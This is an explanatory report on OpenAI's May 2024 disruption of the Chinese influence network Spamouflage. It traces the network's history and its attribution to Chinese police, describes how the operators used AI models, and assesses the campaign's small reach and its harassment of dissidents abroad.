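# OpenAI's May 2024 disruption of the Chinese influence network Spamouflage

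## The Spamouflage network and OpenAI's report

On 30 May 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had disrupted five covert influence operations over the previous three months and closed the accounts linked to them. The operations had used OpenAI's models for fairly ordinary tasks, such as writing comments and articles, translating, proofreading, inventing names and biographies for fake accounts, and fixing simple code. One of the five was Spamouflage, a large and long-running network of fake accounts that praises the Chinese government and attacks its critics. Other research teams call it Dragonbridge or Storm-1376.

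OpenAI's full report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide their identity or aims. An office that defends a government's policy through a hundred accounts of invented private citizens is therefore running a covert operation, while an embassy that posts the same defence under its own name is not.

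The shorter announcement, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), listed four operations besides Spamouflage:

- Bad Grammar, a Russian operation that nobody had reported before, posted short political comments on the messaging app Telegram, aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States.
- Doppelganger, also Russian and already well known for imitating the websites of real news outlets, used the models to write comments in five languages and to translate and edit articles.
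- The International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian operation, generated and translated long articles and headlines for its own website.
- Zero Zeno was OpenAI's nickname for the work of STOIC, an Israeli political campaign firm, which generated articles and comments, many of them about the war in Gaza, for Instagram, Facebook, X and several websites.

The people behind Spamouflage used OpenAI's models to study social media, write posts in several languages and debug website code. Almost nobody outside the network responded to the posts. OpenAI's case study *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) ranks the network among the most intensively researched influence operations in the world, so the company's findings can be compared with a long record of earlier research.

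### The network before 2024

Graphika, a firm that studies networks of accounts on social media, named Spamouflage in September 2019. The month before, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube had removed accounts linked to the Chinese state, and Twitter then published more than 3.5 million tweets from them. Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019), in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, noticed that several of the Twitter accounts kept sharing links to Rumor Shredder, a YouTube channel that mostly attacked Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire living in New York. When the analysts searched all three platforms for the channel's headlines and links, they found another network, much cruder than the one just removed, pushing the same videos.

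The network's accounts typically scattered a few political posts among TikTok clips, landscape photographs, cats and inspirational sayings. The last three posts on one Facebook page were recipes for fish with onions and for tofu rolls, and a video praising Hong Kong's police. The analysts thought the filler was spam meant to camouflage the political posts, so they called the network "Spamouflage Dragon".

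Many of the accounts had previously belonged to other people. A YouTube channel under the name Michael Welsh had collected about 796,000 views, nearly all of them for episodes of *The Good Life*, a 1970s British comedy. After more than two years without a post, the channel published a video in June 2019 urging Hong Kongers to support the extradition law that had set off the protests there. On Facebook, accounts that had belonged to young men in Bangladesh suddenly began posting in Chinese, and a friend of one of the men asked him, in Bengali, what he had just said. Graphika concluded that the operators had hurriedly bought or hijacked accounts like these without deleting the old posts.

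The network started by targeting Guo in the second half of 2018 and added attacks on the Hong Kong protesters in April 2019. It survived takedowns, and in early 2020 its operators opened new accounts, revived dormant ones and began posting about COVID-19, as Nimmo, François and colleagues found in *Return of the (Spamouflage) Dragon*. The operators added videos in English that June.

By early 2021 the network covered a much wider range of subjects. *Spamouflage Breakout*, by Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng, sorted its output into five themes: Guo, the Hong Kong democracy movement, Chinese achievements, American failures, and the rivalry between the two countries. American failures had become the largest theme. The analysts counted over 1,400 different videos in just under a year, most of which reacted to events within 36 hours. One video from 7 January 2021 used 17-hour-old footage of the riot at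 the US Capitol. The videos attacked Donald Trump, then his secretary of state Mike Pompeo, then the Democrats as well. The analysts therefore thought that the operators cared less about who won American elections than about making American democracy look broken.

In August 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had taken down 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts. About 560,000 accounts followed the Pages, but Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023) judged in *Adversarial Threat Report* that the operators had probably acquired the Pages from spammers, along with fake followers mainly from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil.

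Meta's findings about the network's extent probably matter more than the account totals. Its investigators started from public reports of activity against a human-rights group elsewhere on the internet in late 2022, and followed it to more than 50 platforms and forums, including Reddit, TikTok, Pinterest and local discussion boards in Nigeria, Indonesia and Australia. Meta had been deleting separate clusters of spam since August 2019, and distinctive errors and shared patterns of behaviour now allowed it to treat them as one operation. Rosen (2023), in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, described it as the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation in the world.

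### Who runs it

Attribution in this field means a judgement about who is behind an operation, ideally with a stated degree of confidence. For Spamouflage, that judgement changed considerably over four years.

Graphika's analysts initially doubted that a state was involved. The accounts were cheap, the expansion into Hong Kong politics looked rushed, and some of the automation was so poor that videos cut out after two seconds. In 2019, Nimmo and colleagues concluded that unknown individuals were probably running the network, and that it was smaller and less professional than the state-backed operation the platforms had exposed that August. Their reasoning was sensible enough, but in hindsight its weakness was the assumption that a state would have run a more competent operation.

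By early 2021 the firm had partly changed its view. Chinese diplomats had amplified Spamouflage accounts on Twitter hundreds of times, the videos closely followed official messaging, and the speed and volume of production suggested significant resources. Nimmo and colleagues wrote that the network increasingly resembled a "state-aligned" propaganda operation. They found no evidence that the diplomats knew they were promoting fake accounts, and they did not claim that the government ran the network.

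In April 2023, American prosecutors unsealed a complaint in Brooklyn against 34 officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged to a Beijing task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group, whose members created thousands of fake personas on Twitter and other sites. Ministry headquarters allegedly chose the topics, including Hong Kong, Xinjiang and the murder of George Floyd. New members received a written guide to creating and maintaining fake accounts, and the group rewarded officers who ran several personas without getting caught.

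The court documents also contain examples of the posts. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that in September 2021 a Facebook user called Marlon Pindos, supposedly from the Philippines, posted a video mocking a critic of the Chinese government who had fled to New York, and other accounts added insults in Chinese. According to Lawfare, the two charges are conspiracy to transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment. All 34 officers remained at large, presumably in China, so no court has tested the allegations.

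The complaint does not mention Spamouflage, but Meta's August 2023 report links the network to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". Meta's investigators also published evidence of how the work was organised. Clusters of accounts in different parts of China, some hundreds of miles apart, used the same proxy servers. Hundreds of accounts posted the same supposedly personal comment, occasionally with what looked like a serial number still attached, as if someone had copied it from a numbered list. Activity rose in mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, stopped at lunch and supper time, and picked up again in the evening.

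All of this is strong evidence of centrally directed shift work in China, but it does not in itself point to the police. Meta reported that its investigation had found links to the police but did not describe them.

The prosecutors' detailed description of a police unit did not name the network, and Meta, which did name it, did not show its evidence about the police. O'Sullivan, Devine and Gordon reported in *China is using the world's largest known online disinformation operation* that a Meta spokesperson and private researchers had told CNN the activity in the complaint was part of Spamouflage. The article also quotes Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, who denied the allegations, said that they had "no factual evidence or legal basis" and called them politically motivated.

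OpenAI did not make an independent attribution in May 2024. Its case study cites Meta's finding and says the FBI had attributed some of the operation's social media activity to a unit within the Ministry of Public Security. However, the complaint does not link the unit's accounts to Spamouflage. Meta and the researchers made that link. OpenAI's own small clue was that some of the accounts it banned had generated comments in Chinese praising a visit to Uzbekistan by the Minister of Public Security, a subject Spamouflage was not known to have covered before. A police unit would have an obvious reason to flatter its own minister, but a contractor working for one might too.

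In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI reported banning a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had been editing status reports describing "cyber special operations" against critics in China and abroad. These operations appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's summary of the case does not call them Spamouflage.

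The evidence makes it likely that Chinese police ran at least part of the network. It is much less clear whether the 912 group ran all of it or was one of several offices working from the same list.

### In what sense the report was a first

OpenAI had already reported on the abuse of its models before May 2024, although The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says* called the May report the company's first on the subject. On 14 February 2024, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had disrupted five state-affiliated groups: Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon from China, Crimson Sandstorm from Iran, Emerald Sleet from North Korea and Forest Blizzard from Russia.

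Those groups were hackers who had used the models to look up companies and intelligence agencies, get help with scripts, research how malware avoids detection, and draft phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Spamouflage's operators would use the models for some of the same everyday tasks, such as translation and debugging. But the groups in the February announcement were trying to get into computer systems or gather intelligence, while the operations in the May report were trying to change what people thought or to intimidate them.

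The May disclosure was also more detailed than the one in February 2024. In February, OpenAI gave each group a sentence or so and left the technical detail to a Microsoft blog post. In May, it published a 39-page report with a case study of each operation, screenshots of the posts, an estimate of how far they had spread, and web domains that outside researchers could check. OpenAI seems to count the February 2024 disclosure as the start of the series, since its February 2026 report refers to two years of publishing threat reports.

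GZERO Media's *Generative influence* described the May report as the first major move by an AI company, as opposed to a social media platform, to police the use of its tools for influence operations. Platforms had been doing this for years and already published reports like OpenAI's. Meta had published findings on covert operations since about 2017, and its latest quarterly report, released the day before OpenAI's, included several operations that used AI to make images, video and text, as Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024) noted.

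OpenAI had also hired Ben Nimmo, who knew how to write this kind of report. He is the principal investigator on its intelligence and investigations team and the only author named in the full report. He told Axios, in *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns*, that the company published the report partly to set out what it had observed, when people were left to guess what might be happening.

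Nimmo had by then been writing about Spamouflage for nearly five years. He was the first-named author of Graphika's reports in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and then, as Meta's global threat intelligence lead, of the 2023 report that tied the network to Chinese law enforcement. Few people were better placed to recognise its habits in a new setting. But because of his role at all three companies, Graphika, Meta and OpenAI should not count as three independent sources, even though each had its own data and Nimmo had co-authors at Graphika and Meta. The Justice Department's case is the main evidence from outside these companies, but linking it to Spamouflage depends on an identification that Meta helped to make.

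## What the operators used the models for

OpenAI banned "a small number of accounts" tied to Spamouflage. It published none of their prompts, but its case study describes the tasks the operators gave the models. The examples date from 2023 and early 2024 and come from several separate efforts.

### Reading social media

According to OpenAI's full report, the operators used the models to summarise large numbers of social media posts, especially in Chinese, and to analyse their sentiment. Sentiment analysis sorts texts by the attitude they express, for instance whether a post about a government policy is favourable, hostile or neutral. A person can easily do this for a few dozen posts, but doing it for thousands is very slow.

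The operators also asked the models to summarise posts by critics of the Chinese government. Other questions were about news and current events, methods of analysing social media, and how to apply for developer accounts on social media platforms. A developer account lets a programmer connect software to a platform to collect posts, or sometimes publish them, automatically. The operators could have wanted one for either purpose.

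It is hard to know where the results of this research went, because summaries leave no public trace, unlike blog articles, which can be found and matched. The operators might have used the summaries to choose topics, draft replies to critics or brief their superiors. Briefing is at least plausible, given a later case. In February 2025, according to GBH, an American public broadcaster, OpenAI described a different China-linked operation that claimed to send Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West. The people behind it used the models to debug code and write descriptions of their monitoring tool for sales pitches.

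### Fixing code

For programming, the operators asked the models to find faults in code they already had. OpenAI's announcement mentions code for managing databases and websites, but describes only one of the sites, revealscum[.]com. (The brackets stop the address from working as a link.)

In 2023 an operator asked OpenAI's models for help with code that set the theme (the layout and appearance) of a WordPress website. The site, written in Chinese, criticised members of the Chinese diaspora who had spoken out against the Chinese government, called them "traitors" and published their personal information. OpenAI found that its models had not generated any of the site's content.

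The models therefore helped little, and a competent web developer could probably have managed without them. But nobody had publicly reported the site before, and the request for help seems to have led OpenAI's investigators to it. The site's domain was the only indicator OpenAI published in the case study. In 2026, OpenAI found that a ChatGPT user had described the site's purpose as putting psychological pressure on dissidents.

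### Writing articles and comments

Most of the text the operators generated was in Chinese, with less in English, Japanese and Korean. They seem to have wanted both better writing and more of it, since they used the models to correct grammatical errors and to produce dozens of short comments in several languages.

The articles about Fukushima were part of a large Spamouflage campaign in many languages, which Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) describes. The campaign responded to Japan's release of treated radioactive wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant into the Pacific, which began on 24 August 2023. The posts cast doubt on the International Atomic Energy Agency's assessment that the release was safe, and some accused the United States of deliberately poisoning other countries. Hundreds of the posts were in Korean, on South Korean sites such as Tistory and Kakao Story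 and elsewhere.

In late 2023 the operators used OpenAI's models to write a few articles in English, Japanese, Chinese, Korean and Russian accusing Japan of damaging the marine environment. OpenAI found them on platforms including Medium, Blogspot and ameblo.jp, a Japanese blogging site. The articles were a small addition to a large campaign. Microsoft also thought some of the campaign's content showed signs of AI generation, citing memes and images as examples. OpenAI's case study mentions no images made for Spamouflage, so the network was probably using other companies' tools too.

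The Chinese-language material covered a wider range of subjects. Some of it criticised abuses against Native Americans, and some attacked the US government and Microsoft for exposing Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. In May 2023, Microsoft had publicly attributed attacks on US critical infrastructure to the group. Other posts praised the Chinese government's cooperation with foreign law enforcement.

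The comments about the Minister of Public Security's trip to Uzbekistan belong with that last theme. They probably refer to a visit that the President of Uzbekistan (2024) announced on 1 April 2024, saying he had received a delegation led by the minister, Wang Xiaohong, and discussed joint efforts against security threats. The comments were in Chinese, so the operators were presumably not trying to persuade Uzbeks.

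In English, the operators mostly attacked individuals. Their targets included Richard Gere, the American actor who campaigns for Tibet, and Cai Xia, a dissident and former professor at the Central Party School, which trains Chinese Communist Party officials.

### The thread against Cai Xia

In April 2024 the operators generated a series of short English comments criticising Cai. One account on X posted the first comment, and other accounts posted the rest as replies. OpenAI published a screenshot of the first comment and ten replies, all of which its models had written. OpenAI saw no replies from real accounts, and thought the operators probably wanted to make it look as if real people had engaged with the post.

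Replies make a post on X look like something people are discussing rather than ignoring, at least to a reader who does not check who wrote them. The operators could create that appearance without attracting any real users.

The operators did not need a language model to write replies, but a model can easily produce ten differently worded ones in fluent English. In 2023 Meta had found hundreds of Spamouflage accounts posting the same comment word for word, which is fairly easy for a platform or a suspicious reader to notice. If AI improved the network's methods at all, it was probably by varying the replies, although almost nobody seems to have seen them.

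### How much of the output was AI-generated

OpenAI judged that AI generated only a minority of the network's content. Many of the X and Medium accounts that posted text from OpenAI's models also had a larger number of posts, in English and Chinese, that people appeared to have written. One X account posted AI-generated content on 19 April 2024. Three days later it posted a text and an image that both seemed to be made by a person.

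The investigators identified AI-written posts by comparing public posts with text that the banned accounts had generated. Many of the other posts contained unidiomatic English, which suggested that a person had written them, since the models rarely make the mistakes of someone writing in a foreign language. The operators posted handwritten text both before and after the AI-generated posts started, so they were using the two side by side rather than switching from one to the other.

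OpenAI's records are good evidence about the accounts it examined, but weaker evidence about the whole network. Another company's model could still have written a post that matches nothing in those records. Awkward English makes that less likely, but poor translation software could also produce awkward English, and this clue doesn't help with the posts in Chinese.

In an April 2024 report, Microsoft described Spamouflage as the most prolific user of AI content among the China-linked influence operations it tracked. The network had used AI-generated news anchors since at least February 2023, and some of the later ones were made with CapCut, a video tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. It had also used AI-generated photographs to illustrate conspiracy theories about the August 2023 wildfires in Hawaii. On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, it posted audio clips,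 probably AI-generated, in which the businessman Terry Gou appeared to endorse a candidate.

Microsoft's and OpenAI's findings are compatible. Microsoft counted more than 175 websites and 58 languages in the network's operations, and a network that large could use more AI than its rivals while still making most of its material by hand. But OpenAI's estimate is based mainly on written posts, and the network may have used AI more heavily for pictures and video.

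### Personal uses

Some operators also used the models for personal tasks. One researched camera lenses, and another had a model complete what appears to have been a test assignment for members of the Chinese Communist Party.

The assignment suggests that at least one operator belonged to the Party or was doing homework for someone who did. This is consistent with a police unit, but the Party has tens of millions of members, and many work for private companies. The lenses don't indicate who employed the operators. They suggest that the operators were careless about separating their own business from their work, and that OpenAI could observe far more than the finished posts available to a social media platform.

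### Refusals

OpenAI does not report that its models refused any request from Spamouflage. Its announcement presents refusals as an important defence and says the models repeatedly refused operators' requests, but the specific examples in the May 2024 report concern other operations. OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) reports that the models refused to draw cartoons of European politicians and critics of Russia. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) reports that they refused to give personal information to operators researching people in Israel who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, a trade union organisation. Bad Grammar's operators exposed themselves by posting the models' refusal messages.

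OpenAI may have refused some of Spamouflage's requests without reporting it. Most requests probably went through because they looked ordinary. A request to repair a website theme or summarise posts looks much the same whoever makes it, and a short comment criticising a public figure is ordinary political writing. The deception in the Cai Xia thread was in posting the comments from fake accounts, which happened on X, outside OpenAI's service.

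OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a later case in which the models did refuse a similar request. China-linked users asked for short comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, and the models would not write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The models may have become stricter since 2024, or these users may have asked for something cruder.

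### Later users who documented their work

In June 2025 OpenAI described China-linked users who had also used its models for office paperwork. It called their operation "Sneer Review", after its attacks on a Taiwanese game in which players resist the Chinese Communist Party. The users generated dozens of critical comments about the game, then a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash.

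OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) describes a network that often posted a comment from one account and replies from others, much as Spamouflage had done with Cai Xia. It sometimes did so on a larger scale, as when its users generated 220 comments for one TikTok video, which displayed 199.

The operators also had ChatGPT write a performance review of the operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the review included timelines, the platforms targeted and instructions for routine account upkeep, starting with logging in to each account and checking that it was active. Investigators saw activity on social media that closely matched the procedures in the review. The operators had ChatGPT write an essay as well, in the style of an official public security paper, on how police personnel should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on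 the rule of law.

The Sneer Review users described their operation's methods in a performance review. The Spamouflage case study includes no similar document, so OpenAI's investigators had to work out that operation's methods from scattered requests and public posts.

OpenAI did not link Sneer Review to Spamouflage, and the two should count as separate cases. One Sneer Review user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, which is a different body from the police, but OpenAI could not verify the claim. Both operations had fake accounts reply to their own posts, but this is weak evidence of a connection because the Israeli firm STOIC did the same.

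A shared target is also weak evidence that two campaigns have the same operators. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reported on a campaign that OpenAI called "Sponsored Discontent". Its users, like Spamouflage's, generated English comments attacking Cai Xia. They also produced Spanish articles critical of the United States and placed them on Latin American news sites. The attacks on Cai could mean that the same people were involved, or only that several Chinese operations regarded her as an enemy.

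## How far the operation reached and whom it could harm

Almost nobody outside Spamouflage responded to its posts before its operators began using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI found no sign that the models changed this. The company rated the operation Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 while working at Graphika.

### How the Breakout Scale works

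Researchers who expose influence operations seldom know what the operators were trying to achieve, which makes it hard to judge whether they succeeded. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, tried to get round this by using only evidence that other people can check and that exists from the moment a post goes up. His categories depend on how many platforms an operation spreads across, how many communities it reaches, and who passes its content on:

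- Category 1: the operation spreads within one community on one platform.
- Category 2: it spreads within one community on several platforms, or through several communities on one platform.
- Category 3: it spreads through several communities on several platforms.
- Category 4: mainstream media repeat its content.
- Category 5: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
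- Category 6: it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

According to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, one advantage of the scale is that analysts can use it without measuring whether the targets changed their behaviour. A rating is therefore only an estimate of probable impact.

OpenAI put Spamouflage in Category 2 because it posted on many platforms but there was no evidence that outsiders had significantly amplified it, so the "one community" in the scale's definition was more or less the network itself.

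The difference between Category 1 and Category 2 here is only the number of platforms, so an operator could presumably move from 1 to 2 by opening an account on another website. Two China-linked operations received these different ratings, though neither found an audience. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes the Category 1 operation, which posted only on X and got little or no response to most of its posts. OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025) describes the Category 2 operation, which posted on X, Instagram and TikTok, and often got replies only from the operators' own accounts.

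Higher ratings do not closely match audience size either. In a February 2026 report, OpenAI gave a low Category 4 rating to an operation defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The operation's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but Argentine news sites had published some of its articles. OpenAI gave only a high Category 3 rating to a content farm for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, because no mainstream outlet had picked up the content.

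### What OpenAI could see

None of the Spamouflage blogs, articles or accounts that OpenAI identified attracted many followers, or many views, likes, replies or shares from real people outside the operation. For some posts, the only visible views came from OpenAI's investigators. The thread attacking Cai Xia had no likes or reposts.

Public engagement counts were almost as low as they could be, but they show only part of what happened. OpenAI could assess only the accounts it had found, many of them by searching for text its own models had written. View counts also don't identify the viewers. The platforms have much better records, but they delete evidence when they remove accounts.

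Account takedowns can remove much of the evidence of a campaign's reach, as a later case shows. In 2025 the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement reported on a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and recorded that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. In what remained, OpenAI found no YouTube video with more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views.

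OpenAI's finding about Spamouflage, at least, agrees with nearly everyone else's. Meta reported in 2023 that the network struggled to reach people beyond its own fake accounts, and independent researchers had been describing the same failure for years. The main exception became public two months before OpenAI's report.

### The accounts that found an audience

On 1 April 2024 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank in London, published research by Elise Thomas on Spamouflage accounts with real followers. *Pro-CCP Spamouflage campaign experiments with new tactics targeting the US* (2024) identified four accounts on X that posed convincingly as Donald Trump supporters, and a fifth that posed as Greek but commented on American politics.

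The history of one account, @WubbaLubbaDub18, suggests that talking to real users helped its posts get a response. Its operator started in 2020 with ordinary Spamouflage material, such as posts in Chinese smearing Hong Kong's protesters. After a year of silence, the account returned in May 2023 with posts in English and AI-generated film posters, but nobody responded. In mid-May the operator began talking to genuine Trump supporters. By the end of the month the posts were getting dozens of reactions, and most continued to get tens or hundreds until at least February 2024. The operator also bought X's Premium subscription at some point, which makes replies more prominent, so the conversations may not explain all of the improvement.

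Another operator invented "Ben", a 43-year-old Trump supporter in Los Angeles, using photographs from a Danish travel blog. The Trump-supporter accounts gained followers through "follow trains", in which users with similar politics agree to follow one another. On 18 February 2024 "Ben" posted a clip from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with a false story that Joe Biden and the CIA had sent a neo-Nazi leader to fight in Ukraine. Alex Jones, an American conspiracy theorist who had more than two million followers, shared it. By 4 March, Jones's post had about 365,500 views and the original about 416,100.

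Thomas did not rate these accounts on the Breakout Scale, but Jones is prominent enough that his share arguably meets the criteria for Category 5. However, his followers saw a Russian story about Ukraine. In September 2023, there was a better test of whether the method could serve Beijing, when Spamouflage was promoting a new Huawei phone as a Chinese victory over American sanctions. The usual accounts got almost no response. @WubbaLubbaDub18 presented the phone as a failure by Biden, and Thomas found that its two posts drew hundreds of apparently genuine reactions and between 16,000 and 20,000 views each.

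Thomas also studied a group of Spamouflage accounts that turned to immigration, guns and drag queens in the summer of 2023, sometimes copying viral posts from popular right-wing accounts. Even with these American topics, nearly all their engagement came from other Spamouflage accounts, and they mostly reposted one another. Their positions were also inconsistent, since they supported reparations for Black Americans but claimed that Black people were the real racists.

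X suspended three of the accounts several days after Thomas exposed them. How much these accounts should change the general picture depends on how many others there were, which nobody outside the platforms can easily find out. Thomas explained in *How a Chinese Influence Operation Is Targeting Pro-Trump Communities Online* (2024) that she could link the accounts to Spamouflage only because the operators had reused old ones without deleting the earlier posts. New accounts would have been extremely difficult to detect.

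Researchers recognise Spamouflage partly by its clumsiness, which probably biases the whole record towards accounts that fail. OpenAI's method of tracing text from its own models could also have missed "Ben", whose spelling and grammar mistakes suggested to Thomas that a person was writing the posts.

More recent findings, however, do not suggest that the network had a large undetected success. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2026), published days before the American midterm elections, identified three sets of Spamouflage-linked activity in which accounts posed as US voters. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) reports that one account had more than 200,000 followers but presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked or bought the account, and the followers may well have joined before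 it began posting about politics. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told Tang there was "no chance" of the network swaying a real political conversation. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied any interference in American elections.

### Why better text did not bring an audience

Spamouflage had problems besides poor English. Thomas compared the network to people selling knock-off trainers. It posts constantly from low-quality accounts, and X's spam filters automatically hide some of the replies. Its accounts rarely talk to anyone outside the network. For several years the operators gave English and Chinese speakers the same videos, which had a robotic English narrator and Chinese subtitles and were unlikely to appeal to either group. Thomas suspected that bored junior staff or contractors did the work, with targets for how much they posted but not for whether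 the posts were effective.

A language model can correct the grammar of such a post and write ten replies to it, but the post still comes from an account that nobody follows.

OpenAI's February 2026 investigation of Rybar provides a rough test of how much a tweet's reach depends on the account that posts it. A user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than whether AI had written the text.

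Wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 to one between tweets from the same batch, though there were only six tweets and some may have been better written than others. Because AI wrote all six, the comparison cannot show whether a person would have done better or worse. OpenAI's wider experience was similar, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), which quotes Nimmo as saying that the operations in OpenAI's June 2025 report did not generally get more engagement because of AI.

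*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful measurement of AI's effect on a working propaganda outlet. It examines 22,889 articles from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian operation. Until September 2023, the site's operators copied articles from other websites almost word for word. Then they began having OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite them, and occasionally left the model's notes in the published text. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and covered a wider range of topics.

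The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, some published before the switch and some after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with their arguments. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore seems to have let the operators publish much more without making the articles less convincing, although Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes at the site around the same time.

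The researchers did not measure how many people read DC Weekly, and their survey participants had to read the articles, unlike people scrolling through X. The site's best-known success was a fabricated story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look real, and the wider Russian network did much of the spreading.

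AI did little for Spamouflage, perhaps because AI mainly adds volume, and the network already produced far more posts than people wanted to read. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* likewise found that AI had made influence operations faster and larger, while the quality of their content stayed low.

### Harm without an audience

Linvill told Tang that the network had been more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts very frequently attack and harass members of the Chinese diaspora. A post meant to frighten someone can work even if only that person reads it.

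The clearest example is revealscum[.]com, a website whose code a Spamouflage operator had debugged with OpenAI's models. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed in one prompt that Chinese teams had built a website with sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents, to put psychological pressure on them. The user called that website a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", and OpenAI found the same phrase, in Chinese, in the logo of revealscum[.]com.

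The match is good evidence that the user was describing the same site, but not of what happened to the people named there. But a dissident who finds their face and personal details under the heading "traitor" has reason to worry, even if few others have visited the page.

The same user described other tactics that didn't need a willing audience. In one, operators posted abusive replies to the dissident Hui Bo, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints to X about his answers. They also claimed to have created dozens of copies of his account so that people searching for him would find the fakes. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and searches for him showed impostors instead. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints. On Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, it found five more accounts impersonating Hui, all created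 on the same day, and similar batches for the dissidents Cai Xia and Li Ying.

The user reported little engagement. According to one update, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. Genuine engagement may have been even lower, since some of the shares and comments could have come from the unit's own accounts.

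But the user also claimed that the harassment had caused dissidents to lose followers, post less or give up entirely. OpenAI wrote that it could not prove or disprove all of these claims, because some would require data that only the platforms hold and others concerned offline events. Officials describing their own unit's work have a reason to exaggerate, and three of the targets the user named, including Li and Hui, still had active X accounts at the end of November 2025. However, the post counts seem too low to be exaggerated, unless the unit thought 150 was a good result. OpenAI also found online activity that closely resembled several of the user's descriptions.

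The threats are more serious because the Chinese state can reach a critic's relatives. According to the user, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's family, photographed them and circulated the pictures online as if they were authentic. Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026), of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told Canada's immigration board in *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate* that threats against family members in China are a specific feature of the government's monitoring of Chinese people abroad. Their submission makes the poster story more plausible but does not confirm it.

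According to Taiwan News, Nimmo told reporters that this was a case of transnational repression, which means a state's harassment or intimidation of its critics abroad.

### Whether reach is the right measure

In the company newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, accepted that the campaign against Takaichi drew limited engagement, but proposed judging such operations by institutional capacity instead of virality. The user's reports described a permanent programme with teams in several provinces, including 300 operators in the user's own province.

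Capacity is a reasonable basis for judging what an operation might do later. An organisation with hundreds of staff can survive many takedowns and keep experimenting, and "Ben" shows that a fairly easy change of method could work. But capacity is a poor measure of effect. Staff numbers and post counts measure effort, so a large office of unmotivated employees filling quotas would score highly. The figures also come from the same reports that Baker acknowledged OpenAI could not fully verify.

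OpenAI still uses the Breakout Scale. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), it rated a fake think tank a low Category 3, then added that the operation's infrastructure mattered more than its audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral better than those that don't. The framework it proposes also considers how far an operation becomes part of a community, which would help in assessing an account like "Ben". It is less clear how that would capture a dissident's decision to stop posting.

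SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a stricter standard, defining influence as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. Where Spamouflage was trying to persuade the public, low view counts are strong evidence that it had little influence, because people cannot be persuaded by posts they never see. Measuring intimidation means comparing what dissidents said with what they would have said if left alone. The evidence would have to come largely from the dissidents themselves, who could report whether they posted less, lost accounts or heard from frightened relatives. OpenAI's 2024 impact assessment covered only views, followers and amplification, so it does not show how the people named on revealscum[.]com were affected.

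## What company threat reports can and cannot show

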